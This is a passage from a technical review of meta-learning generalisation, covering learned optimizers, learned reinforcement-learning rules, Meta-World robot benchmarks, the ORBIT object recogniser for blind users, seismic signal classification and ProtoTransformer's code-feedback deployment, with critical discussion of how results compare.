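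*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) describes another approach, an optimizer that stores averages of past gradients over different periods and learns how much weight to give each one. Every update is therefore a combination of past gradients, which prevents the learned network from producing arbitrary directions. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four tasks, with networks of at most 8,450 parameters.

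They tested it on 12 new tasks: two small language models, an image classifier and nine graph networks, which work on data such as citations between papers. The table shows the average improvement over Adam with fixed standard settings. For the language models, their optimizer updated only some of the parameters, and Adam updated the rest.

| Optimizer | Settings chosen for each task? | Average gain over fixed Adam |
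|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | no | +5.32% |
| VeLO | no | +4.46% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | yes | +3.72% |
| Adam | yes | +2.91% |
| AdamW | yes | +2.84% |
| Celo2 | no | −6.01% |

Celo2 probably did poorly largely because of its step size. Choi and colleagues used a constant 0.001 for the image classifier and graph networks, whereas Moudgil and colleagues had found 0.000046 best for their own image classifier and had always reduced the step size over time. The experiment shows how well Celo2 performs without task-specific tuning, but not how well its update rule can perform.

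VeLO had higher average accuracy than tuned Adam on all nine graph networks, although Metz and colleagues do not list graph networks among its training tasks. This result is more surprising given VeLO's difficulties on MLCommons. The graph networks had at most 475,000 parameters, so VeLO may work better on a new type of network than on a much larger one. In that case, "similar to the training tasks" would mainly mean similar in size. Choi and colleagues' optimizer also did not beat Adam on their largest model, a language model with 109.5 million parameters, where both reached a loss of 7.410.

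### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes in response to the rewards it receives from its environment, such as a game. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule that was learned entirely in toy environments but could also train agents to play Atari games, though not as well as the best hand-designed rules.

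DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, scaled this idea up. Many agents play different games and share one meta-network, which sets the loss that each agent minimises. The meta-network uses the agent's rewards and predictions, including some predictions whose meaning the designers leave open. The researchers measure the agents' performance and adjust the meta-network to improve it. They can then use the finished rule to train a new agent from scratch. As davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, points out, this differs from the usual kind of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts quickly to a new task.

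The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. davidlxu reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The researchers had developed the rule on the same games, so the score is weak evidence of generalisation. Disco57 also performed well when Oh and colleagues tested it on two unseen collections, the generated games of ProcGen and the 3D worlds of DMLab-30.

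They then added those two collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both versions on three games that neither had trained on: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Disco103 was stronger overall. Oh and colleagues say performance improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments and with the total amount of experience. But Disco103 trained on 46 more environments than Disco57, and many of them were harder, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from diversity alone.

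### Ways of learning a reinforcement-learning rule

A neural network is only one way to represent a rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways of finding and representing rules:

- training a neural network directly
- training a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first
- searching for a formula that imitates the network
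- asking a language model to propose rules as code, starting from a good hand-designed one

They used these methods to learn different parts of the training process, such as the optimizer or the penalty on large changes in an agent's behaviour. In most experiments, they learned each rule in either one simulated robot environment or a set of four small Atari-like games, then tested it in other environments.

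The language model's rules for the penalty were the worst in the training environments and the best in new ones. They closely resembled PPO, the widely used hand-designed algorithm from which the search had started. The same happened with a learned optimizer that keeps a memory of earlier steps. The neural network had overfitted to its training games, while the language model's best proposal was almost identical to Adam and did better in new environments.

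This advantage had the same drawback as Celo2's, because the researchers had tuned settings in the language model's proposed rules, such as the step size, for each environment, including the new ones. The language model also failed badly on an optimizer with many unfamiliar inputs, though the directly trained network could use those inputs. The language model was o3-mini, from early 2025, so a current one might do much better.

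A simple formula was not enough for good generalisation either. Formulas that imitated a trained network rarely outperformed it, and some produced invalid numbers in new environments. Training a second network of the same size to imitate the first sometimes helped a little. Goldie and colleagues ran meta-training only once for each method, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Varied training or built-in invariance

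These results suggest two explanations for wide generalisation. Varied training tasks may force the system to learn a rule that works broadly, or the designers may build in invariances, so that certain changes to the input, such as multiplying all gradients by 1,000, don't change the update. Adam has that invariance and works on many problems without any meta-training.

DiscoRL is the best evidence here for varied training, although its larger training set changed several things at once. The contrast between VeLO and Celo2 supports built-in invariance, because Celo2 trained on only four simple tasks but remained stable on a much larger model. However, Celo2 also had a tuned step size and several hand-designed parts. In the comparison with Muon, replacing Celo2's learned network with an ordinary average of gradients made almost no difference to the final loss. Much of Celo2's success with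 large models may therefore come from the parts that were not meta-trained.

Task augmentation is hard to assign to either explanation. It varies the training tasks, but only in the scale of their weights and gradients, so the optimizer learns something close to an invariance. It was also the more important of the two components that Moudgil and colleagues removed. Their results therefore suggest that the right kind of variety can matter more than a large number of different datasets and networks.

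Training four versions of the same optimizer could separate the two explanations. Two would be trained on four image tasks and two on a broad mixture of tasks, and only one in each pair would have normalised and orthogonalised updates. All four would need the same amount of meta-training and the same step-size search, followed by tests on new networks of several sizes. If invariance is the main cause, the normalised version should do about equally well with either set of training tasks. If variety is the main cause, training on the broad mixture should bring even the version without normalisation close to the normalised one.

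For reinforcement learning, a similar test would compare a rule learned on 57 Atari games with one learned on 57 environments drawn from Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30. If total experience were the same and the environments were similarly difficult, any advantage of the rule learned on the mixed set on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban would be much better evidence that diversity helps than the comparison between Disco57 and Disco103.

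## Robot manipulation tasks never seen in training

Most meta-reinforcement learning, unlike DiscoRL, produces one agent that can adapt to a new task within a few attempts, called episodes. The agent has to collect its own support set of observations, actions and rewards. In RL², which Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent is a recurrent network with a memory that it updates at every step and keeps from one episode to the next. Suppose a robot arm must push a block to a spot it cannot see. If pushing left raised the reward in the first episode, the agent can remember this and push left straight away in the second. This is a form of in-context learning, whereas MAML takes gradient steps based on the rewards from its first episodes.

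### A new position or a new kind of task

Such agents are usually tested on Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or placing an object on a shelf. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that all 50 share. An action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to set its fingers. An observation is 39 numbers: the gripper's position and opening, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same values one step earlier, and the position of the goal.

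Researchers use three versions of the benchmark for meta-learning:

- ML1 has a single kind of task, such as pushing, and tests the agent on new positions.
- ML10 has ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing.
- ML45 has 45 kinds for training and five others for testing.

A new goal position is a parametric variation, because a few numbers fully describe how the tasks differ. If an arm can push a block 20 cm and 40 cm, pushing it 30 cm takes the same movement with a different end point. Opening a drawer instead is a non-parametric variation, because the arm has to take hold of a handle and pull, which changing the goal coordinates of a pushing task can't describe. ML10 and ML45 contain both variations, since they include different kinds of task and change the positions within each kind.

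The held-out kinds of task partly resemble those used in training. ML10, for example, trains the agent to open a door and close a drawer, then tests it on closing a door and opening a drawer.

### How standard methods do on the held-out kinds

McLean and colleagues ran MAML and RL² on ML10 and ML45 with ten random seeds. Each agent had ten episodes to adapt to a test task, followed by three scored episodes for each goal position. McLean and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods with the benchmark's newer reward functions, and they call the overall performance modest.

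Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran MAML themselves and report its results on each task in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*. They compare it with imitation learning methods that train for 200 steps on ten demonstrations of each new task. DP3, an existing imitation method, first trains on all the training tasks together. DAMI, which the paper introduces, adds MAML's meta-training and also receives a written instruction and a complete demonstration while it acts.

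| Held-out task in ML10 | MAML | DP3 | DAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door close | 94.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Drawer open | 22.67% | 70.33% | 100.00% |
| Lever pull | 5.33% | 44.67% | 45.33% |
| Sweep into | 24.67% | 16.67% | 28.00% |
| Shelf place | 0.00% | 12.67% | 10.67% |
| Average | 29.33% | 48.87% | 56.80% |

Closing a door accounts for almost two-thirds of MAML's average success rate across the five test tasks, and MAML averages only 13% on the other four. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) also found that MAML's success varied widely between types of manipulation. With so few test tasks, one easy task can make a method look far more general than it is.

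MAML did poorly on the training tasks too, so its low scores on held-out tasks are only partly a failure to generalise. In the runs by Shang and colleagues, it succeeded 39.60% of the time on ML10's training tasks and 7.93% on ML45's. An agent that has not learned to push or pick things up has little to transfer. DAMI is a better test of transfer because it learned most of the training tasks. Its success rate fell from 87.23% on ML10's training tasks to 56.80% on the held-out ones, and from 79.05% to 37.53% on ML45.

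The benefit of meta-training is uncertain. A version of DP3 with MAML's meta-training scored 55.07% on ML10's held-out tasks, about six points above ordinary DP3, but both scores varied by around seven points between evaluation seeds. On ML45, ordinary DP3 and DAMI both scored 37.53%. The imitation scores are probably too high, because each one averages the results of the five saved versions of the system that did best on that test task. Someone using the robot on a new task would not know which versions those were.

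### Whether more training tasks help

McLean and colleagues built ML25, a task set between ML10 and ML45 in size. They found that MAML performed about equally well on new kinds of tasks with all three sets, even though ML45 has more than four times as many training tasks as ML10.

Results from other studies differ on whether more varied training helps. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded attempts at the training tasks. Their method succeeded on 15.0% of held-out attempts in ML10 and 24.0% in ML45, and they conclude that more varied training helps. In the experiments by Shang and colleagues, MAML's success rate fell from 29.33% in ML10 to 12.53% in ML45, and DAMI's also fell.

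None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of training tasks, because ML10 and ML45 have different test tasks. ML45 tests skills such as unlocking a door and picking an object out of a bin, which may be harder or easier than ML10's five test tasks. An increase from 15% to 24% could therefore come from easier test tasks, while harder ones could cancel out a real benefit and leave the result flat. A fair experiment would keep the same five test tasks and train on 10, 25 and 45 others. The new release of Meta-World allows this by letting users create their own sets of tasks.

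### A reward function that changed without notice

Some published results on Meta-World are not comparable because the benchmark's reward functions changed without documentation. The reward guides training by scoring every step, while success separately measures whether the arm completed the task. The original rewards, now called V1, were adapted from a single function for picking up an object and placing it. For that task, V1 starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 on success. A new set, V2, later overwrote V1, with rewards from about 0 to 10 on every task. Researchers kept publishing results under the same benchmark name, some using V1 and some using V2.

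McLean and colleagues ran the methods with both versions. RL² did much worse with V1 than with V2, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input, and rewards as high as 1,200 make the network hard to train. MAML did about equally well with either version. A comparison on V1 would therefore favour MAML, while one on V2 would show no significant difference between the two methods.

The clearest example of a misleading ranking comes from multi-task learning, where agents train and test on the same tasks. A published comparison on ten tasks gave 71.8% for a method called Soft Modularization and 88.7% for a newer one, MOORE. But the first figure came from V1 and the second from V2. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on both versions, Soft Modularization was ahead each time:

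| Method | V1 rewards | V2 rewards | Gain from V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 13.5 points |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 21.8 points |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 47.4 points |

The only way to correct old results is to run the methods again with the same rewards. Adding a fixed number of points wouldn't work, because the change helped some methods far more than others. The new release keeps both versions and lets users choose one explicitly.

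### METTA and the visible goal

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, October 2026) reported success rates above 50% on the held-out kinds of task in both ML10 and ML45. Its largest lead over other methods was about 40 points.

METTA has one memory for the current episode and another for earlier ones. The first is a small neural network whose weights change while the arm moves. At every step, METTA turns the latest observation, action and reward into two vectors, k and v, and adjusts the small network f to predict v from k slightly better:

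M ← M − η∇ ½‖f(k; M) − v‖²

Here M is the weights of the small network and η is the step size. In the simplest case, the network has a single weight and f(k; M) = M·k. If M = 0, k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.5, the gradient is −2, so M rises to 1. If the same pair comes up again, M rises to 1.5, so the memory stores an association more accurately the more often it recurs.

This memory resets at the start of each episode. At the end of an episode, METTA stores a short summary, and in later episodes an attention layer retrieves the summaries that seem useful. Meta-training determines how METTA forms k and v and how it chooses actions, and both stay fixed during a test.

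The summaries appear to matter more than the changing weights on ML10. Without summaries, success on held-out tasks stayed at around 30%. When Najar and colleagues kept the summaries but switched off the weight updates within episodes, success hardly changed. They say this is because the agent can see the goal in their version of ML10, so it mainly has to identify the kind of task. In ML1's pushing task, where they hid the goal, the updates made a large difference in the first episode, and the version without them was still behind after 25 episodes.

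The visible goal is also the main obstacle to comparing METTA with earlier results. McLean and colleagues state that in meta-reinforcement learning the benchmark replaces the goal's coordinates with zeros. Najar and colleagues show the goal in ML10 and ML45, and call this the standard convention among the methods they compare. The two studies differ in other ways as well:

| | Meta-World+ | METTA |
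|---|---|---|
| Goal in ML10 and ML45 | hidden | visible |
| Episodes on a test task | 10 to adapt, then 3 for each goal position | 25 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |

A robot arm has to work out what to do and, if the goal is hidden, where to do it. Comparing METTA's 50% with the modest results in Meta-World+ doesn't show how much the new memory helps, because some of the difference may come from the easier test with visible goals or from the extra episodes.

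The comparison within the METTA study is more informative. Najar and colleagues gave METTA, RL², MAML and five other methods the same amount of practice with the goal visible, and METTA did much better than the rest on the held-out kinds of task. This is good evidence that METTA learns better under those conditions, although the other methods kept their default settings and might have improved with tuning or longer training. Running METTA on ML10 with the goal hidden would show how much its success depends on seeing the goal.

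METTA's internal representations of held-out tasks lay near those of related training tasks. The agent may therefore succeed partly by matching a new task to a similar one from training, which would work less well if the test tasks were unlike any it had trained on.

### Between and beyond the training range

Even a new position can be difficult if it lies outside the range the agent trained on. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) divided the possible goals in ML1 into an inner region and the area around it. They tested interpolation by training agents on the outer goals and evaluating them on the inner ones, and extrapolation by doing the reverse. The table shows five of the nine methods they compared, including their own, TAVT. VariBAD keeps a probability distribution over possible tasks, and AMAGO is a transformer that reads the history of its episodes.

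| Test | MAML | RL² | VariBAD | AMAGO | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, same range as training | 97% | 95% | 73% | 71% | 98% |
| Reach, interpolation | 56% | 86% | 82% | 93% | 96% |
| Reach, extrapolation | 48% | 73% | 82% | 43% | 99% |
| Push, same range as training | 94% | 98% | 88% | 87% | 98% |
| Push, interpolation | 78% | 79% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Push, extrapolation | 55% | 38% | 65% | 83% | 92% |

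On the standard pushing test, RL² did as well as any other method, but it had the second-lowest score of these five on interpolation and the lowest on extrapolation. The standard version of ML1 draws training and test goals from the same range, so it would not have shown this weakness. Interpolation was sometimes hard too. On reaching, MAML's score fell 41 points when the test goals lay in a gap within the training range and 49 points when they lay beyond it.

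TAVT keeps its scores high by generating extra tasks during training. It represents each training task as a vector and mixes these vectors with weights that add up to one. If two tasks are represented by the numbers 1 and 2, equal weights of 0.5 give 1.5, a task between them, while weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give 2.5, a task beyond them. A learned model then predicts the rewards and movements for the generated task, and the agent trains on those predictions. Goals outside the original range therefore differ less from TAVT's training tasks than from those of the other methods. The technique suits tasks that vary along a continuous scale. It is less clear what a task halfway between pushing a block and opening a drawer would be. Kim and colleagues did not test TAVT on ML10 or ML45.

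Nakhaei and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated robots that run or turn an object. Their agent infers the task from its recent experience, using a representation learned by predicting several steps ahead. In the interpolation tests, the target speed fell in a gap between the training speeds. In the extrapolation tests, both the speed and the length of a body part were outside the training range. The scores are total rewards.

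| Robot | Test | Training range | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | interpolation | 706 | 756 |
| Finger | interpolation | 943 | 948 |
| Walker | interpolation | 786 | 773 |
| Cheetah | extrapolation | 935 | 866 |
| Finger | extrapolation | 972 | 887 |
| Walker | extrapolation | 937 | 788 |

Interpolation barely lowered the score, while extrapolation lowered it by 7% to 16%. But a one-legged hopper did about as well with body masses outside the training range (583) as inside it (566). The largest drop, from 756 to 411, was for a four-legged robot that had to walk in a given direction. That result is hard to interpret because the "new" angles were more than half a turn from zero, so they pointed in directions that the training range already covered.

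In ML10, the same method's success rate fell from 83.5% on the kinds of task used in training to 15.0% on held-out kinds. Success rates and total rewards are different measures, but that doesn't explain so large a contrast. Good performance on new positions or speeds, even ones outside the training range, is therefore weak evidence that an agent can learn a new kind of task.

### Physical robots and other bodies

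Tests on physical robots are still small. Shang and colleagues tried DAMI on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a gripper and a depth camera. DAMI performed five tasks it had trained on directly, and two new ones after 500 more training steps on demonstrations. They report that it succeeded more often than existing methods in several comparisons across simulation and the physical arm. Two new tasks are too few to show how often the method would work on others.

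In RLBench, another simulator, success rates depended heavily on the choice of tasks. DAMI trained on 25 tasks and averaged a 10.80% success rate on five new ones. It opened a door in 53% of attempts and an oven in 1%, but never turned on a television, took out a light bulb or removed an item from a drawer. DP3 averaged 9.93%, and all its successes came from opening the door.

*Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a physical four-rotor drone delivered various payloads without further training. The job stays the same when the payload changes, so this is closer to a parametric variation than to a new kind of task. The paper also explains that adaptation on real machines is difficult because MAML-based methods usually need at least one trial run in the new conditions, and a failed run with a drone can be expensive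 or dangerous.

Meta-World leaves out several problems that a robot would face outside a simulator. Its agents receive the exact position of every object, so they don't have to find a drawer handle in a camera image. Each of the 39 numbers in an observation keeps the same role in every task, and the same four numbers always control the same arm. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent could cope with a new sensor, a new gripper or an arm with a different number of joints.

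Some researchers have begun to work on transfer between bodies. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a system that learns about tasks with a simplified agent, then passes that knowledge as intermediate goals to agents with different bodies. Each of these agents still has to learn its own movements. McLean and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include different robot bodies and a wider range of tasks between those in ML1, where only positions change, and those in ML10 and ML45, where the test tasks are of entirely new kinds.

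## Few-shot learners on data from users and instruments

*ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around a teachable object recogniser, a phone app that helps blind people find belongings such as their keys. The user films a few of their own belongings, and the app learns to recognise them. Unlike the agents in Meta-World, the app has only camera images to work from, and these may be blurred or badly aimed.

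### Objects filmed by blind people

Blind and low-vision volunteers recorded the data with an accessible iPhone app. The researchers asked for videos because a video is more likely than a photograph to capture the object and takes less effort than repeated attempts at one picture. Seventy-seven people contributed 3,822 videos of 486 objects, including keys, wallets, remote controls, guide canes and Braille readers. Of these videos, 2,996 are "clean", with the object on its own, and 826 are "cluttered", with the object among other things.

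Each task is one person's set of objects. Massiceti and colleagues merged the smallest contributions, which left 67 users, then trained on 44 of them and tested on 17 others. The training and test users come from the same group of volunteers, so assumption 1 holds reasonably well, as it does when each task is one person's handwriting.

The support set always consists of clean videos. The queries are frames from other clean videos in the easier test and from cluttered videos in the main test. The main test therefore breaks assumption 2, that support and query come from the same source. Massiceti and colleagues consider it closer to real use, because people would teach the app one object at a time and then point it at a crowded table.

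The table shows the share of frames that each method classified correctly. Every test user has at least five objects, so random guessing would average at most 20%. CNAPs is a network that takes the support set as input and outputs the parameters of a classifier. The last column covers systems trained on Meta-Dataset's images instead of other users' videos.

| Method | Clean | Cluttered | Clean, after training on Meta-Dataset |
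|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 65.16% | 50.34% | 58.98% |
| CNAPs | 66.15% | 51.47% | 51.86% |
| MAML | 70.58% | 51.67% | 42.55% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 69.47% | 53.73% | 61.01% |

Accuracy was 15 to 19 points lower on cluttered videos. Objects slipping out of view can explain only a small part of this, since the object was visible in about 95% of the cluttered frames. The drop reflects both the shift between support and query videos and the difficulty of crowded scenes, which are harder to classify even for a system that has learned from them. The benchmark can't separate these two causes because it has no test with cluttered videos in the support set.

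The last column shows the results when assumption 1 fails instead. MAML was the best method on clean videos when trained on other users. When trained on Meta-Dataset, it lost 28 points and became the worst, while the prototypical network lost only six. Meta-Dataset is varied, but most of its pictures are sharp and well framed.

Accuracy also varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. With the prototypical network, accuracy on cluttered videos was as low as 25% for some users, about half the average and too low for an app to be useful to them.

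Fine-tuning did slightly better on cluttered videos, but it needed 50 gradient steps and about 100 times as much computation per user as the prototypical network, which needs only one pass through the support videos. The extra computation matters if the learning has to happen on a phone.

### Later results on the same videos

Larger images and better networks soon raised the scores. In *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021), the meta-learners set new records on clean videos but only roughly matched fine-tuning on cluttered ones. The paper suggests that cluttered scenes may need a system that first locates the object. *Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022) used a different method, which beat fine-tuning by two points on clean frames but only marginally on cluttered ones.

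*FiT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2022) starts with networks already trained on large photograph collections and adapts them to each user. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns only a small number of values that rescale and shift the network's internal signals. BiT, the older method in the paper's comparison, adjusts every weight.

| System | Clean | Cluttered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
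| Fine-tuning, 2021 | 69.5% | 53.7% | 15.8 points |
| Prototypical network, trained on Meta-Dataset, 2022 | 71.6% | 63.0% | 8.6 points |
| BiT, 2022 | 82.4% | 67.7% | 14.7 points |
| FiT, 2022 | 83.5% | 67.4% | 16.1 points |

FiT's accuracy was about 14 points higher than the 2021 fine-tuning result on both clean and cluttered videos, so the gap between the two kinds of video hardly changed. Better features raised accuracy overall but did not reduce the loss in accuracy when a model learned from clean examples and was tested on cluttered scenes. The prototypical network had a smaller gap, partly because it was much less accurate on clean videos.

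Gu, Chi and colleagues, who won a 2022 competition on ORBIT, raised a prototypical network's accuracy on cluttered frames from 66.30% to 71.69% in *Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition* (2022). More than half of the gain came from a small transformer that adjusts all of a user's prototypes together to emphasise what distinguishes that person's objects from one another. Sampling the support videos evenly instead of at random added about 1.5 points. Removing support clips in which no object seemed visible added only 0.12 points, so empty clips were apparently not the main problem.

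This system trained on other ORBIT users, whereas FiT trained only on general photographs before adapting to the new user. It scored about four points higher than FiT on cluttered videos with a smaller network, which suggests that training on other blind people's videos helps, though the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure. Gu and colleagues list the shift between support and query videos as future work.

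Large pre-trained models don't remove the need for personal examples. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP without any support set. Their accuracy was on average 15 points lower on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web, and no version closed the gap. CLIP was also worse at recognising objects related to disability, such as guide canes, which a blind user would want to find. On ORBIT's clean frames, the average accuracy was 58.9% for ordinary objects and 41.8% for objects related to disability. On cluttered frames, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. These versions of CLIP are several years old, and newer models may do better.

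### Earthquake signals

Scientific instruments produce a similar mismatch when sensors drift or researchers move them to new sites. *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (Myren, Parikh and Klein, 2026) studies whether meta-learning helps. In each task, a network classifies five-second recordings as containing a seismic signal or only noise.

Most of their data are semi-synthetic. They simulated the signals and added real background noise five times as strong. The simulator has five settings, such as the shape of the initial pulse and the number of layers in the ground. Each has three values, so the combinations give 3⁵ = 243 tasks. For a harder test, they made another 35 tasks from recordings of real earthquakes, grouped by how clearly the signal stood out.

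The test tasks were chosen to be unlike the training tasks. Similarity was measured by training a separate network on each task and comparing how pairs of networks represented the same recordings internally. Networks trained on similar tasks also did better on each other's recordings, which suggests that the measure is useful. A clustering program then split the simulated tasks into 141 for training and validation and 102 for testing.

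The comparison had three kinds of system:

- two simplified versions of MAML, called FOMAML and Reptile, which avoid second derivatives
- a network trained in the ordinary way on all the training tasks pooled, then fine-tuned on each new task
- a network trained from scratch on each new task

Myren and colleagues varied the number of training examples per task, the number of examples of the new task (from 1 to 50 per class) and the size of the network (from 389 to 274,017 parameters).

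Meta-learning had the clearest advantage when data were scarce or the network was small. It usually reached good accuracy within a few steps and was less prone to overfitting afterwards. With more data and larger networks, ordinary training followed by fine-tuning matched it. On the real earthquakes, which differed more from the training data, meta-learning did as well as or better than ordinary training under almost all conditions. On the simulated test tasks, which method did better depended on the amount of data and the size of the network.

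These accuracies are the highest each system reached during 20 steps of fine-tuning. A seismologist with five labelled recordings could not tell which step was best. With ordinary training, accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell, so the method probably looks better in this comparison than it would in use.

Training from scratch beat both approaches on the real earthquakes when there were many training examples per task. However, the from-scratch networks received three times as many examples from the new task as the others did, up to 150 per class compared with 50. The result therefore shows that plenty of labels for the new task can make earlier training unnecessary, but it does not compare the methods on equal data.

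#### Resemblance and diversity

The study also tested whether meta-training should favour diverse tasks. The clustering program had arranged the tasks in a tree, with similar tasks on neighbouring branches. Uniform sampling gave every training task the same chance of being chosen, while diverse sampling chose unusual tasks more often and near-duplicates less often. It did this by giving a task reached after k forks a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. A task that branched off alone at the second fork would have a weight of 1/4, while each task in a crowded group six forks down would have a weight of 1/64.

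Diverse sampling reduced accuracy on the simulated test tasks, when it gave more weight to training tasks that were less like them. It raised accuracy on the real earthquakes, when the training tasks it favoured were more like the test tasks. Myren and colleagues conclude that resemblance between training and test tasks mattered more than diversity alone.

This comparison is small, with two sampling methods and two test sets, and the researchers did not vary the number of training tasks. But it agrees with the kinase experiment, where adding assays of distant enzymes made predictions worse. It also suggests a practical reason to want diversity. Someone who doesn't know what the new tasks will be can't choose training tasks that resemble them, but a varied collection is more likely to include some.

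Similarity between tasks is hard to measure in advance. By the researchers' measure, the real and simulated tasks were moderately similar, yet the networks adapted much more slowly to the real ones.

### Feedback on student code

A meta-learned system has also worked well with thousands of real users. Code in Place, a free online programming course from Stanford University, had about 12,000 students in 2021. At the end of the course, they answered five programming questions. Stanford AI Lab (2021) estimated that marking all the answers by hand would take eight months of work.

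*ProtoTransformer* (Wu, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that marks students' programs after seeing a few marked examples. Teachers mark answers to an exam question with a rubric, a list of possible mistakes such as inserting text in the wrong place. Each possible mistake is one task with two classes, programs that contain the mistake and programs that don't. The system is a prototypical network that takes code as input instead of images. A transformer turns each program into a vector, with the text of the question and of the rubric item as additional input. The system computes each class's prototype from about ten marked programs.

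Wu and colleagues took 259 tasks from eight exams in an introductory Stanford course, held out 20 for testing, and used the other 239 for meta-training. That is very few by the standards of image benchmarks, so they added artificial tasks that needed no marking, such as predicting which error message a program would produce. They also started from a network already trained on a large collection of code.

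They tested the system in three ways, each less like the training data than the one before. They measured average precision, which is high when programs that contain the mistake rank above those that don't. The baseline was a pre-trained network fitted separately to each task's few examples.

| What was new in the test | ProtoTransformer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Some rubric items | 84.2% | 66.9% |
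| Whole questions | 88.1% | 64.5% |
| A whole exam | 74.2% | 65.8% |

Teaching assistants who marked the same programs agreed with each other 82.5% of the time, and Wu and colleagues use this rate as the human score. The system beat it on new rubric items and new questions but fell eight points short on a new exam, which is the closest of the three to what a teacher would need.

#### The deployment

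In the course, the system gave feedback on about 16,000 student solutions. Students had to mark each piece of feedback with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, without knowing whether the system or a human teacher had written it. They agreed with 97.9% of the system's feedback and 96.7% of the teachers', a difference that is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The 1,096 students who answered a survey gave the system an average of 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness. Stanford AI Lab found no significant differences in quality between genders or countries.

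This is a real success, and the blind comparison with teachers makes it much more convincing than the ratings alone would. The ratings measure whether students agreed with the feedback, not whether it was correct. A beginner may not notice that the feedback missed a mistake, and some of the feedback presumably confirmed that part of a solution was right, which few students would dispute. But Stanford AI Lab reports that the system's lead came from feedback that suggested an improvement, so the system was not just better at reassuring students.

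The new tasks were close to the old ones. The five questions were new, but they matched the earlier exams in difficulty and scope, and correct answers were about as long. The Stanford course's instructors also ran Code in Place. Volunteers marked some of the new solutions to provide the support sets, so support and query programs came from the same students answering the same questions. Assumptions 1 and 2 therefore held fairly well. The feedback had no effect on grades, which made mistakes less serious.

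An experiment with homework shows how much this closeness matters. Wu and colleagues used marked solutions to 55 homework assignments. These solutions were about eight times as long as exam answers. Adding them to the exam tasks alone improved the results by one or two points, but adding them when the artificial tasks were also in use made the results five points worse.

Wu and colleagues left out any rubric option with fewer than 20 positive examples, because the support and query sets each needed ten. The scores therefore do not cover the rarest mistakes, which often come from the students who most need help. A teacher would have to mark about 5,000 programs to find ten examples of a mistake that one student in 500 makes. If a mistake isn't in the rubric, no task exists for it, so the system cannot report it.

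### Few-shot learning in assistive tools

Benchmark scores are much more common than reports of how few-shot systems perform once people depend on them. Developers do build such systems. *VisionAId* (2026) describes a phone assistant that learns to recognise a personal object from a few photographs taken from different angles, then guides the user towards it with spoken instructions and directional sound. *RoboFind* (2026) describes a prototype in which the user records four short videos of an object and a four-legged robot then searches for it.

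*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments about AI assistants in general, most of which do not learn from a user's own examples. Although 87% used or would use one, respondents reported misidentified objects and trouble with poor lighting, background clutter and overlapping objects, much the same conditions that lower accuracy on ORBIT. Many also said it was hard to check whether an answer was right.

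That last problem makes a confident wrong answer especially harmful. Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested twelve openly available models on videos recorded by blind people. In one example, a model was asked what a parcel said and answered "Amazon", although the video did not show enough to tell. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may more often respond that a question can't be answered.

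### Queries of unknown class

A few-shot classifier usually cannot answer that a query belongs to none of the support classes, because of the closed-world assumption that every query belongs to one of them. Its probabilities for such a query can be very misleading.

Suppose that embeddings are single numbers and the two class averages are at 0 and 4. For a query at x, a standard prototypical network, which uses squared distances, gives the second class a probability of

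1 / (1 + e^−(8x − 16))

because x² − (x − 4)² = 8x − 16. The table also shows the result with plain distances, which ProtoTransformer uses in a scaled form.

| Query | Distance to each average | Probability of second class, squared distances | Probability of second class, plain distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 99.97% | 88% |
| 4 | 4 and 0 | 99.99999% | 98% |
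| 20 | 20 and 16 | practically 100% | 98% |

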